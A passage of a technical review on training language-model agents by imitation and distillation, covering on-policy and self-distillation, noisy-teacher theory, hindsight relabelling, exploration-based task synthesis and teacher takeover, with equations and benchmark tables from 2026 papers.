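Whether a developer may train on another model's outputs depends on that model's terms of use or licence. OpenAI and Anthropic have long forbidden customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. The MIT and Apache licences, which are common for open-weight models, set no limits on such training. The disputes of 2026 have been about enforcement. In February, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI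 told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models.

### Teaching on the student's own runs

Transcripts don't show what the teacher would do after one of the student's mistakes, which is the gap that DAgger filled by querying the expert. *On-policy distillation* fills it for language models. The student attempts the task, and the teacher reads the student's run and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In its usual form, the loss is

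$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $s_1, \dots, s_H$ are the situations in the student's run $\tau$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

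It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree, and swapping them changes its value. It is called the *forward* divergence when the teacher comes first and the *reverse* divergence when the student comes first, as in the loss above.

The direction matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose a teacher fixes a bug either with a small patch or by rewriting the function, and very rarely leaves a broken mixture of the two. Suppose also that a small student can only end up in one of two ways:

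| | Patch | Broken mixture | Rewrite | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | | |
| Student that spreads out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Student that specialises | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward divergence heavily penalises a student for missing something that the teacher does, so it is lower for the student that spreads out, even though that student leaves broken code a third of the time. The reverse divergence penalises a student for doing what the teacher would hardly ever do, so it is lower for the specialist. Cloning from transcripts minimises the forward divergence, because the average log loss equals that divergence plus a constant. Either direction can be used with either model's runs, and several of the methods below compute the forward divergence on the student's runs.

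Each token in the student's run gets its own score, whereas a test suite gives one pass or fail for the whole run. If the student gave a token probability 0.1 and the teacher would have given it 0.5, the token's score is $\log(0.5/0.1) \approx 1.6$. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.01, the score is −3.9. However, the developers have to generate new student runs throughout training and run the teacher over each of them. They also need the teacher's token probabilities, which a company that sells access to a closed model may not provide.

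*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) shows that common on-policy losses can favor the worse of two candidate students. In its example, the bad student often visits a situation that the good one handles poorly but would almost never reach. The losses compare both students on the runs of whichever is acting, so if training starts with the bad one, the good one looks worse and training never switches to it. The paper's correction gives less weight to situations that a candidate would rarely reach itself. The paper also proves that a learner using only the teacher's runs can, in principle, attain the best possible rate for the reverse divergence. Since the student's runs are not strictly necessary, the practical advantage of on-policy distillation needs another explanation.

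### Teachers that err, and teachers that the student cannot match

By the theorem of Foster and colleagues, plain cloning of a clean expert is already as good as any method in the worst case. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, drop the clean expert. In their model, the teacher follows the right policy $\pi^*$ most of the time but draws its action from a noise distribution $\nu$ with probability $\eta$:

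$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s).$$

The student sees only the noisy teacher but has to do as well as the clean one. If the clean expert is deterministic, the number of transcripts that cloning needs in order to get within an error $\varepsilon$ grows as

$$n \sim \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)^{H+2}},$$

where $H$ is the length of the task and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the student can represent. No method that works from transcripts alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. If the student can instead query the same noisy teacher in the situations it reaches itself, then

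$$n \sim \frac{H^2 \log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2\,(1-\eta)^2}$$

rounds are enough. At an error rate of 1%, going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the first requirement by about 8,500 and the second by 100.

The worst case for training on the teacher's own runs is a task where one error ruins the rest of the run. A teacher that errs on 1% of steps completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts, so its transcripts hardly ever show the right behaviour near the end. A student that reaches those late steps without a mistake can ask the teacher what to do there, and 99% of the answers will be right.

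The result rests on several assumptions:

- The student can represent the clean expert's policy.
- The chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever has gone before.
- The student knows both the error rate $\eta$ and the noise distribution $\nu$.
- The teacher answers in any situation that the student reaches.

Sriraman and colleagues can drop the third assumption if the expert is deterministic, the error rate is not too high, and no single wrong action accounts for too many of the errors. The amount of data needed then doesn't depend on the length of the task. But a teacher that keeps making the same mistake violates the last condition, because its answers don't distinguish a consistent mistake from a deliberate choice.

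The theorem also applies to unfiltered transcripts. A test suite like the one in *Marathoner* discards failed runs before training, but the teacher then has to make extra attempts to replace them. If a single error makes a run fail, the teacher needs about $(1-\eta)^{-H}$ attempts for every transcript that passes. A teacher that notices its errors and recovers needs far fewer.

In the first experiment, small transformers were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out each intermediate result. The teacher was nearly perfect until the experimenters corrupted it so that each token had a 20% chance of being random and every token after the first error was random. Cloning learned fastest from the clean teacher but learned nothing from the noisy one, even after more than a million interactions. Ordinary on-policy distillation also learned nothing from the noisy teacher with either divergence.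 Only the researchers' own variant learned from the noisy teacher, and it reached perfect accuracy. In this variant, the student generates the training runs by taking its most likely token at every step instead of sampling.

Grade-school mathematics gave a similar result, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model teaching a 270-million-parameter student. Sampling the teacher at a very high randomness setting cut its accuracy from 59.89% to zero. With this teacher, only the new variant with the reverse divergence learned anything. So the experiments support teaching on the student's runs when the student acts greedily, and they count against the standard recipe almost as much as against cloning. A student that samples its actions probably goes off course through its own errors, after which the noisy teacher can give it little useful guidance.

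Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, attribute the advantage of online imitation to the student's inability to represent its teacher. To make a teacher that the student could certainly represent, they trained a copy of the student with reinforcement learning. Plain fine-tuning of the original model on the copy's transcripts matched the teacher on an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations came from a far stronger model, or from reference solutions to the puzzle, fine-tuning fell well short of the demonstrator and caused more forgetting.

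They prove that this kind of mismatch can hurt cloning even in a single-step task, where errors can't accumulate. A strong teacher may rarely give answers that a weak student could learn, so its transcripts contain few of them. If the student proposes the answers instead, the teacher can still rate the ones within the student's reach. This works as long as the teacher's ratings agree with real success, or differ from it only in ways the student couldn't exploit anyway.

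The two accounts agree more than they conflict. When the teacher is clean and the student can represent it, cloning does as well as any other method in both sets of experiments. Sriraman and colleagues found that on-policy methods beat cloning on grade-school mathematics even with the clean teacher, but the student was about a quarter of the teacher's size, which is the situation Zhang, Gai and colleagues describe. A 9-billion-parameter student of Kimi K3 has the same problem on a larger scale. The noisy-expert theorem matters most when the student is meant to outperform an unreliable teacher. The remaining disagreement is that Sriraman and colleagues cite practical gains from on-policy distillation when teacher and student share an architecture, whereas the experiments with matched models showed none.

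### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

A model that has just read a worked solution can usually explain how to reach it, so it can teach the version of itself that has not. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn this into a training method called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). For each question $x$ the teacher's prompt also contains an expert demonstration $c$ and asks for an answer in the model's own words. The student sees only the question and writes an answer, and training reduces

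$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

token by token along that answer. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. (The theory calls for the reverse divergence, shown here, but the forward one worked best in practice.) The method acts like reinforcement learning with a reward of $\log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is high for answers that the demonstration makes more likely.

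The aim is to learn without forgetting. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the examples alone and all of them with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration contained the answer, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, but the reasoning was also sound in all 50 cases the researchers read. With the demonstration in its prompt, the model serves as the teacher, and it stayed closer to the original model than ordinary fine-tuning did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

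Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medicine in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began. With SDFT, the model kept all three skills and its scores on six general benchmarks. They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. SDFT answered 89% of the direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. On questions that needed the new facts without mentioning them, SDFT scored 98% and fine-tuning scored 80%.

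The method also preserved a model's ability to reason. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on medical questions before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations that contained no reasoning shortened its answers by 29% and lowered its score to 23.5%, while SDFT raised the score to 43.7%. SDFT required about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. The student also sometimes picked up unwanted habits, such as opening with "Based on the text" when there was no text.

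Koh and colleagues later found that SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, averaging 44.1 on new tasks compared with 52.2. Shenfeld and colleagues had already reported that a 3-billion-parameter model learned too little from its prompt to be a useful teacher, but that SDFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by four points at 7 billion parameters and seven at 14 billion.

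*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on tool use and three science subjects. On every model, SDFT had a lower average than fine-tuning, and model size doesn't explain this result. SDFT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's tool-use score from 52.57 to 35.05, while fine-tuning raised it to 65.98. SDFT did protect the model's old abilities, as its average on five general benchmarks did not fall.

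Both groups were promoting rival methods, so they had less reason to tune SDFT carefully. Still, they agree that SDFT usually forgets less than fine-tuning but often learns less too. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the student's early answers in an unfamiliar field are mostly wrong, and that the teacher's probabilities along a wrong answer are noisy.

They therefore keep the teacher that has read the solution but train the student on the solution instead of on the student's own attempt. The student still learns the teacher's full distribution over next tokens, so it doesn't treat every alternative wording as equally wrong. This beat fine-tuning on all four models by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average, and it needs no student runs. But on tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues had found that training on text the informed teacher had written did worse than training on the student's own answers. Which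 runs are better for a self-teaching model seems to depend on how often the student's own attempts are already heading toward a correct answer.

### Retrospective Self-Distillation

SDFT needs an expert demonstration for every question, which an agent at work rarely has. It does have a record of what happened next. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, build the privileged context from that record. In each of ten rounds the agent attempts 200 tasks, once each, and stores every run in a growing bank. For every turn of every run, the developers then give a second copy of the model a note with four parts:

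- *Precedents* are two earlier successful runs on other tasks, chosen by how many words they share with the current goal.
- *Lessons* are three short pieces of advice that the model has written about this type of task after reading successes and failures.
- A *reflection* names the earliest decisive mistake in the run and a better action.
- *Hindsight* is the rest of the run after the current turn, including the outcome.

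The informed copy doesn't write a better run. It goes through the tokens that the agent actually produced and gives its own probabilities at each point. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi^{(r)}}\left[\sum_i \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid h_{i,j}, c_i)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{i,j})\big)\right],$$

where $\pi^{(r)}$ is the agent in round $r$, $h_{i,j}$ is everything before token $j$ of turn $i$, $c_i$ is the note for that turn, and $q$ is the informed copy. This is the forward divergence on the student's runs. If an agent searched the fridge for a mug that turned up on the desk, the informed copy would give more probability to going to the desk, and training would shift the agent that way. A failed run can therefore teach as well as a successful one. The trained agent works without the note.

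Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and SearchQA (questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia). Each figure below is the percentage of tasks solved or questions answered exactly, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld 8B | ScienceWorld 8B | SearchQA 8B | ALFWorld 14B | ScienceWorld 14B | SearchQA 14B |
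|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.9 | 15.6 | 35.4 | 69.3 | 12.9 | 35.4 |
| RFT | 66.9 | 12.7 | 35.4 | 71.0 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| STaR | 65.3 | 12.7 | 34.4 | 77.8 | 13.6 | 37.6 |
| SFT on successes from 16 attempts per task | 71.6 | 20.8 | 29.7 | 77.7 | 20.4 | 35.5 |
| SFT on ground-truth trajectories | 34.1 | 11.6 | 34.7 | 42.7 | 13.4 | 35.2 |
| Self-distillation with ground-truth context | 70.1 | 3.0 | 37.1 | 82.5 | 3.0 | 38.5 |
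| GRPO | 75.5 | – | 37.3 | 82.6 | – | 37.3 |
| Base model, second attempt after reflection | 76.0 | 17.8 | 37.1 | 76.7 | 18.5 | 38.1 |
| Base model with the note in its prompt | 65.4 | 19.6 | 37.7 | 72.0 | 20.5 | 41.4 |
| Retrospective Self-Distillation | 76.6 | 23.4 | 37.9 | 79.6 | 20.6 | 38.7 |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, here eight. The new method makes only one attempt per task, and on ALFWorld it scores about the same as GRPO with the 8B model and three points lower with the 14B model. It clearly beats RFT on both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. It beats fine-tuning on the successes from 16 attempts by five points on ALFWorld with the 8B model, but by only 0.2 points on ScienceWorld with the 14B model.

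The strangest result is from fine-tuning on ground-truth trajectories, which nearly halved the 8B model's score on ALFWorld. Zhou and colleagues don't explain it, and say only in their appendix that these were successful reference runs. Self-distillation with ground-truth context also used reference trajectories, but gave them to the teacher as context while the student trained on its own runs, and the score rose to 70.1. The trajectories evidently contained useful information, so the damage must have come from copying them token by token.

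The format may be the cause, because the agent has to write a line of reasoning before every action. If the reference runs had little or no reasoning, the model would have learned to act without reasoning, much as Olmo did on the medical demonstrations. ALFWorld's standard solutions also come from a planning program that knows where every object is, so a model trained on them learns to walk straight to an object without learning to search for one.

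On ScienceWorld the pattern reversed. Self-distillation with ground-truth context fell to 3.0 for both models, far below the base model and below copying the same kind of data directly. The researchers don't explain this either. One clue is that when the context was the models' own notes, the informed copy preferred a different token from the agent's about 40% to 55% of the time on ScienceWorld, compared with less than 7% on ALFWorld. If a teacher that has read a reference solution disagrees that often, it may be pushing the agent toward steps that make no sense in its situation.

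SearchQA scores barely changed under any method, and the new method gained only 2.5 and 3.3 points. At 14B, the untrained model scored higher with the note in its prompt (41.4) than the trained model without it (38.7). The note was useful there, but training didn't transfer its contents into the model.

The method's loss needs no rewards from a verifier, which is how Zhou and colleagues describe the whole method, but other steps use success signals. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the environment's own completion signal decides which runs can serve as precedents, and the reflection prompt includes the outcome. Precedents matter most on ScienceWorld, where the 8B model scored 15.1 without them, slightly less than with no training. On ALFWorld, removing precedents lowered the score by only 1.6 points, while removing any one of the other three parts lowered it by about five.

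The teacher also has to change at the right pace. When the teacher was always the original model, ALFWorld scores peaked at 68.2. When it was always the latest version of the student, scores rose to 80.3 in round 7, then fell to 39.4 in round 9 and zero in round 10. Each schedule was run once. The published method therefore updates the teacher to match the student until the benchmark score drops, then freezes it at its best version.

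In an extension, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed changes to how the notes are put together, such as the number of precedents, and the developers kept those that did well on the benchmark. ScienceWorld scores rose to 27.5 and 29.8. Without a quick trial of each proposal before training, the 8B model's score was 23.9, so most of the benefit came from these trials.

### When a privileged teacher cannot be imitated

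A teacher with privileged context can recommend actions that the student has no way of knowing to take. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, work out what the student learns then. Let $z$ be what the student sees, $R$ the hidden context and $q(\cdot \mid z, R)$ the teacher. Under the forward divergence, the best possible student is the average of the teacher over all the contexts that fit what the student sees:

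$$p^*(\cdot \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[q(\cdot \mid z, R)\big].$$

Training cannot remove the remaining loss, which is the conditional mutual information $I(A; R \mid Z)$. This measures how much the teacher's action $A$ reveals about the hidden context $R$ given $Z$.

Suppose a key is in one of two drawers with equal probability, and the teacher knows which one. The teacher always opens the right drawer. A student that doesn't know imitates it best by opening each drawer half the time, and its loss never falls below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If a note on the table gives the key's location, the teacher has no reason to read it, so the student doesn't learn to read it either, even though reading it would be the student's best move.

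To see where this happens, Hossain and colleagues cut off Qwen3 models' attempts at mathematics problems partway and let the models continue, with or without the reference solution. The models had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

| Attempt being continued | 1.7B alone | 1.7B with solution | 4B alone | 4B with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had failed | 37% | 77% | 50% | 67% |
| Had succeeded | 95% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

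With the 1.7B model, showing the teacher an unrelated solution gave 32% on the failed attempts, so the advantage came from the content of the correct solution. Even the answer without any working raised the figure to 61%. The teacher's advantage is therefore concentrated in failed attempts and depends on knowledge that the student won't have. Those attempts also made up about 70% of the training data in standard self-distillation, mostly because the model hit the length limit before it answered.

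Standard self-distillation helped less as models grew. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, the gain was 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion. SDFT's lead over fine-tuning widened with model size, but the two comparisons differ. SDFT taught skills for which the models had no special training, and it was compared with fine-tuning. Standard self-distillation was compared with the model before self-distillation, on mathematics, which such models already do well.

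The proposed remedy, OASIS, samples eight attempts per problem and applies the self-distillation loss only along the shortest correct one. The teacher's extra context is usually one of the student's own failed attempts, so the method needs only final answers, not written solutions. It gained 3.2 to 3.8 points over the base model at all three sizes and beat standard self-distillation by 3.05 points at 8B, but it requires generating many more attempts. In effect it is self-imitation again, except that the student learns the teacher's probabilities along the successful run instead of the run's exact words.

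This is hard to reconcile with Retrospective Self-Distillation, which also trains on failed runs and still improved on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The averaging formula may explain why. Averaging removes the teacher's hindsight knowledge about a single run, such as where a particular mug was, but keeps what also holds for other tasks, such as the order in which to do things or the rooms where mugs tend to be. In SearchQA, the later part of a run mostly reveals the text of the retrieved passages, which is of little use for the next question. That may be why the scores there hardly changed.

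## Obtaining demonstrations when the agent rarely succeeds

An agent that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has very few successes to imitate. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in agents that write control programs for robots and save working code and notes for later tasks. The saved material raised success by an average of 12.0 percentage points where an agent succeeded on 30% to 80% of its attempts without it. Where the agent succeeded less often, the gain was only 3.0 points, though this figure comes from two models on one set of tasks, and one of those models used its saved code in only a fifth of its programs.

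Developers can still build demonstrations for an agent that rarely succeeds, but they need more than a pass or fail result. They can write a new description of what a run achieved, branch off from an expert's path, supply the answer to the task, have a teacher take over partway through, or compare a successful attempt with the failed ones.

### Relabelling failures in hindsight

A run that misses its goal still shows how to reach the state it ended in. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) builds a reinforcement learning method on this idea. It gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

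In their method, the policy receives both the current state and the goal as inputs. After each run, the algorithm stores every step with the original goal and again with a goal the run reached, usually its final state, and computes the reward for each. Changing the goal afterward is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabelling on a string of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random string into a random target, with the same penalty at every step until the two match. At 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an untrained agent almost never reaches the target. A standard algorithm solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

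In behavioural cloning, relabelling only changes the goal in the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{h} \log \pi_\theta(a_h^i \mid s_h^i, \hat g_i),$$

where $\hat g_i$ is something that run $i$ achieved. In the bit game, the algorithm can read $\hat g_i$ off the final state. For a language-model agent, a second model has to read the run and write a request that the run fulfils.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) turns failed runs on websites into demonstrations by writing new requests that the runs do fulfil. For example, an agent might compare seven suppliers and find that the best offer is slightly above the price cap. The run fails the original task, but its complete comparison would satisfy a request without the cap. The pipeline discards runs with serious errors, lists what each remaining run achieved and has one model write a new request. A second, unrelated model then checks that the run fulfils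 it.

The pipeline turned 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, into 2,144 demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.8% of 200 held-out tasks after training on successes alone, and 26.5% with the relabelled runs added. Part of the gain came from a step beyond imitation, which trains the model to prefer the new pairing of request and run to the original one. Without that step, the model scored 24.0%. When Ding attached random requests to the failures, the model still scored 20.4%, so part of the benefit didn't depend on the requests matching the runs. Two more rounds with the model's own failures raised the score to only 28.2%.

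Human annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of accepted requests to be valid. A request counts as valid if the run fulfils it, even if no user would make it. For example, a run that stalled at the checkout might become a request to fill a basket and stop before paying. Ding also leaves the run unchanged, so its reasoning may still mention a price cap that the new request omits. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) avoids this by running the agent again on the rewritten task, and about half of the runs that had failed then pass.

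Lucky runs are a problem here too. Because the outcome determines the new goal, a gamble that succeeded by chance becomes a demonstration of how to win, which is the flaw Paster and colleagues described.

### Exploring first and writing the task afterwards

The agent doesn't need a goal to begin with. Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, let a model explore a website and wrote the instruction afterwards, an approach that the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls reverse synthesis. A model that invents tasks from a site's front page may ask for things that are impossible there, and it can't refer to anything deeper in the site. Instructions written after exploration avoid both problems. The procedure has four steps:

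1. The model takes on the persona of a plausible user and acts on the site.
2. After every four actions, it writes an instruction that would explain the run so far.
3. It then judges whether the run fulfils that instruction. If so, the run so far becomes a demonstration and exploration continues, up to 40 actions. If not, the run ends.
4. For each recorded situation, the model reads the instruction and writes a new action, because the original one came from aimless exploration.

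The last step makes the actions fit the instruction, but the sequence of pages still comes from the original wandering.

With Llama-3.1-70B, this produced more than 10,000 demonstrations on 20 websites. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the demonstrations from WebArena's own sites raised its success rate on WebArena tasks from 1.0% to 16.3%, but this was distillation from a much larger model. When the 8B model explored for itself, about 1,000 runs produced 302 demonstrations, and training on them raised its success rate from 1.0% to 5.3%. The whole gain came from the shopping and map sites, and the model still solved no tasks on the other three sites.

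In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of demonstrations, exploring first gave a 7.2% success rate on WebArena, compared with 4.2% for inventing the instructions first. Keeping the instructions that came from exploration but attempting them from scratch gave 6.0%.

*HATS* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 70% of the traces from random exploration of apps are trivial actions such as opening a menu. Instructions written in one pass also tend to omit details that an agent would need to repeat the run. Shao and colleagues therefore have an agent carry out each instruction from the same starting screen and measure the share of the original actions it reproduces. If the share is below 70%, a model adds the missing details and the agent tries again. Exploration then favours parts of the app where the instructions were hard to get right.

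On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 22.6% after training on this data. The same model scored 11.3% after training on data from OS-Genesis, an earlier method that explores at random and doesn't replay its instructions. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) also records a fresh run once the request is fixed, but gives the agent notes from the exploration to help it succeed. Its training set has 13,824 such runs.

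A task written from a single run can only use what the agent found in that run. *OpenMobile* (2026) pools many runs into a shared memory, so one task can combine functions from different runs. *SEE* (2026) connects the explored screens into a graph and builds trajectories from paths through it, which lets developers set the length of the tasks and which screens they cover. Neither method can produce a demonstration that uses a screen the agent never reached while exploring.

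### Early Experience

Exploration can also branch off from an expert's path, which takes the agent deep into tasks it could not complete alone. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from demonstrations that give the expert's action $a_i$ in each situation $s_i$. In each situation, the untrained agent proposes $K$ other actions $a_i^1, \dots, a_i^K$. The developers execute each one and record the situation $s_i^j$ that follows, such as an error message or the wrong page. They need no reward, because the agent trains on the environment's responses.

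*Implicit world modelling* trains the agent to predict that response:

$$L_{\text{world}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j).$$

For example, an agent that books flights would learn what the page shows after someone enters an invalid date. The same network is then trained on the expert's actions with ordinary behavior cloning.

In *self-reflection*, the model sees the results of the expert's action and of an alternative, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's was better. The agent learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action:

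$$L_{\text{reflect}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i).$$

If the expert clicked on a blue shirt for \$15 and the agent proposed a red one for \$30, the explanation might be that the red shirt exceeds the \$20 budget. This explanation teaches the agent to check the budget, whereas plain cloning would show it only the click on the blue shirt.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods with three models on eight benchmarks. The numbers below are the percentage of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B solved, except on SearchQA, where they measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer.

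| Benchmark | Untrained | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tool use) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions with search) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
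| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat cloning in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, with the same number of training steps. Self-reflection helped most where the agent has to plan under constraints, as in TravelPlanner. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the 8B model scored 63.3% after cloning, 78.1% with world modelling and 72.7% with self-reflection. Both methods also need fewer demonstrations. They beat cloning on the full expert data while using only an eighth of that data on WebShop and half on ALFWorld.

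The explanations have to be based on outcomes the model has observed. When the model justified the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, much as STaR justifies known answers, WebShop success fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to invented facts in the explanations.

Even a well-grounded explanation can rely on hindsight, because the model writes it after receiving both results. It may include a price that appears only after the click, and the trained agent may learn to state such facts before observing them. The method also assumes that the expert's action is the better one, but when there are many alternatives, some will also lead to success. Self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives, whereas world modelling kept improving as the number grew. The alternatives go only one step off the expert's path, so the data include the immediate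 result of a mistake but not how to recover from a long series of them.

### Recording the route with the answer in hand

If developers know the answer to a task, they can give it to the agent and record the steps it takes to reach that answer. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu et al., 2026) uses the resulting *reference trajectories* to improve an agent's harness, which here includes its prompts and skills, while the model's weights stay fixed.

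The agent first attempts each training task up to five times with the answer in its prompt. A judging model rejects any run that merely repeats the answer and keeps, as the reference, the first run that uses suitable tools and reaches the answer through valid steps. The agent then attempts the tasks without the answers. For each failure, an optimising model looks for the earliest action that departs from the reference, on the assumption that most later errors follow from it. It then groups failures with the same cause and edits the harness to fix each group.

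The full method raised accuracy from 43.4% to 86.9% on one of Huawei's in-house datasets, which consists of questions about a telecoms network. Without the reference trajectories, accuracy reached only 57.8%. Jiang and colleagues ran this comparison on one dataset with one model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. The full method also beat three rival methods by 1.8 to 2.9 points on three public benchmarks.

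A run recorded this way may make sense only to someone who already has the answer. For example, if the task is to find which base station drops the most calls, an agent that already knows the answer is station 12 can query that station, see a high number and stop. The judging model might accept the run because each step looks legitimate, even though the agent never compared the stations. Cloning that run would teach the agent to guess a station, the same problem that arises with a privileged teacher.

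*HarnessEvolve* is less exposed to this because it uses the reference only to diagnose failures. It keeps an edit only if accuracy doesn't fall on the current batch of tasks, which the agent attempts without the answers, and doesn't fall noticeably on the previous two batches. A second check rejects edits that copy answers into the harness. The diagnosis can still be wrong, because a task may have several good routes, so the first difference between two runs may not be a mistake.

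### Letting a teacher take over from the student

A stronger model's complete runs show how that model checks and repairs its own work, but a student's work has different faults. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well ten agents check and repair their own work on command-line tasks. The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. On average, they noticed 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they noticed. Multiplying the two averages suggests that an agent catches and fixes about 30% of its wrong solutions.

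Their remedy is to let the student work until it has a complete solution, right or wrong, and then hand the same terminal and history to a teacher, here GLM-5.2. A temporary instruction tells the teacher to test the solution, repair any fault and test again. The developers keep the run if the final result passes the official tests, delete the temporary instruction and fine-tune the student with the loss

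$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \ge t_c} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $t_c$ is the step at which the teacher took over and $s_t$ includes everything the student did before. The student's own steps serve as context, but it doesn't train on them, so it learns the repair without learning the mistake. Unlike DAgger's expert, the teacher carries on to the end instead of naming one action, and the method needs only its text, not its token probabilities.

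Luo and colleagues compared this with cloning the teacher's complete runs on the same 7,400 to 7,600 tasks. TerminalBench 2.1 resembles the training tasks. The training did not cover SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Student | TerminalBench: before | Complete teacher runs | Continuations | SWE-bench: before | Complete teacher runs | Continuations |
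|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

Cloning complete runs barely helped the smallest student on TerminalBench and lowered its SWE-bench score by 26 points. Training on the continuations helped every student on TerminalBench and did little or no harm on SWE-bench.

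To test whether it matters which model wrote the first part, the researchers trained the 9B student on continuations of beginnings written by four different models. The student scored 33.3% with its own beginnings, about 31.6% with those of two larger Qwen models, and 29.2% with the teacher's. This is the expected order, but results varied by several points between runs, so the evidence is modest.

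The teacher can step in only after the student has produced a complete solution, so the method teaches little about tasks where the student gets lost early. The filter also removes every run in which the teacher could not correct the solution. The training data come from the student before training. Once the student improves, it will make different mistakes, which only a new round of collection would cover.

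### Setting failed attempts beside successful ones

When an agent solves a task on some attempts and fails on others, the successes can show where the failures went wrong. *UI-Voyager* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) applies this idea to a 4-billion-parameter model that operates Android phones.

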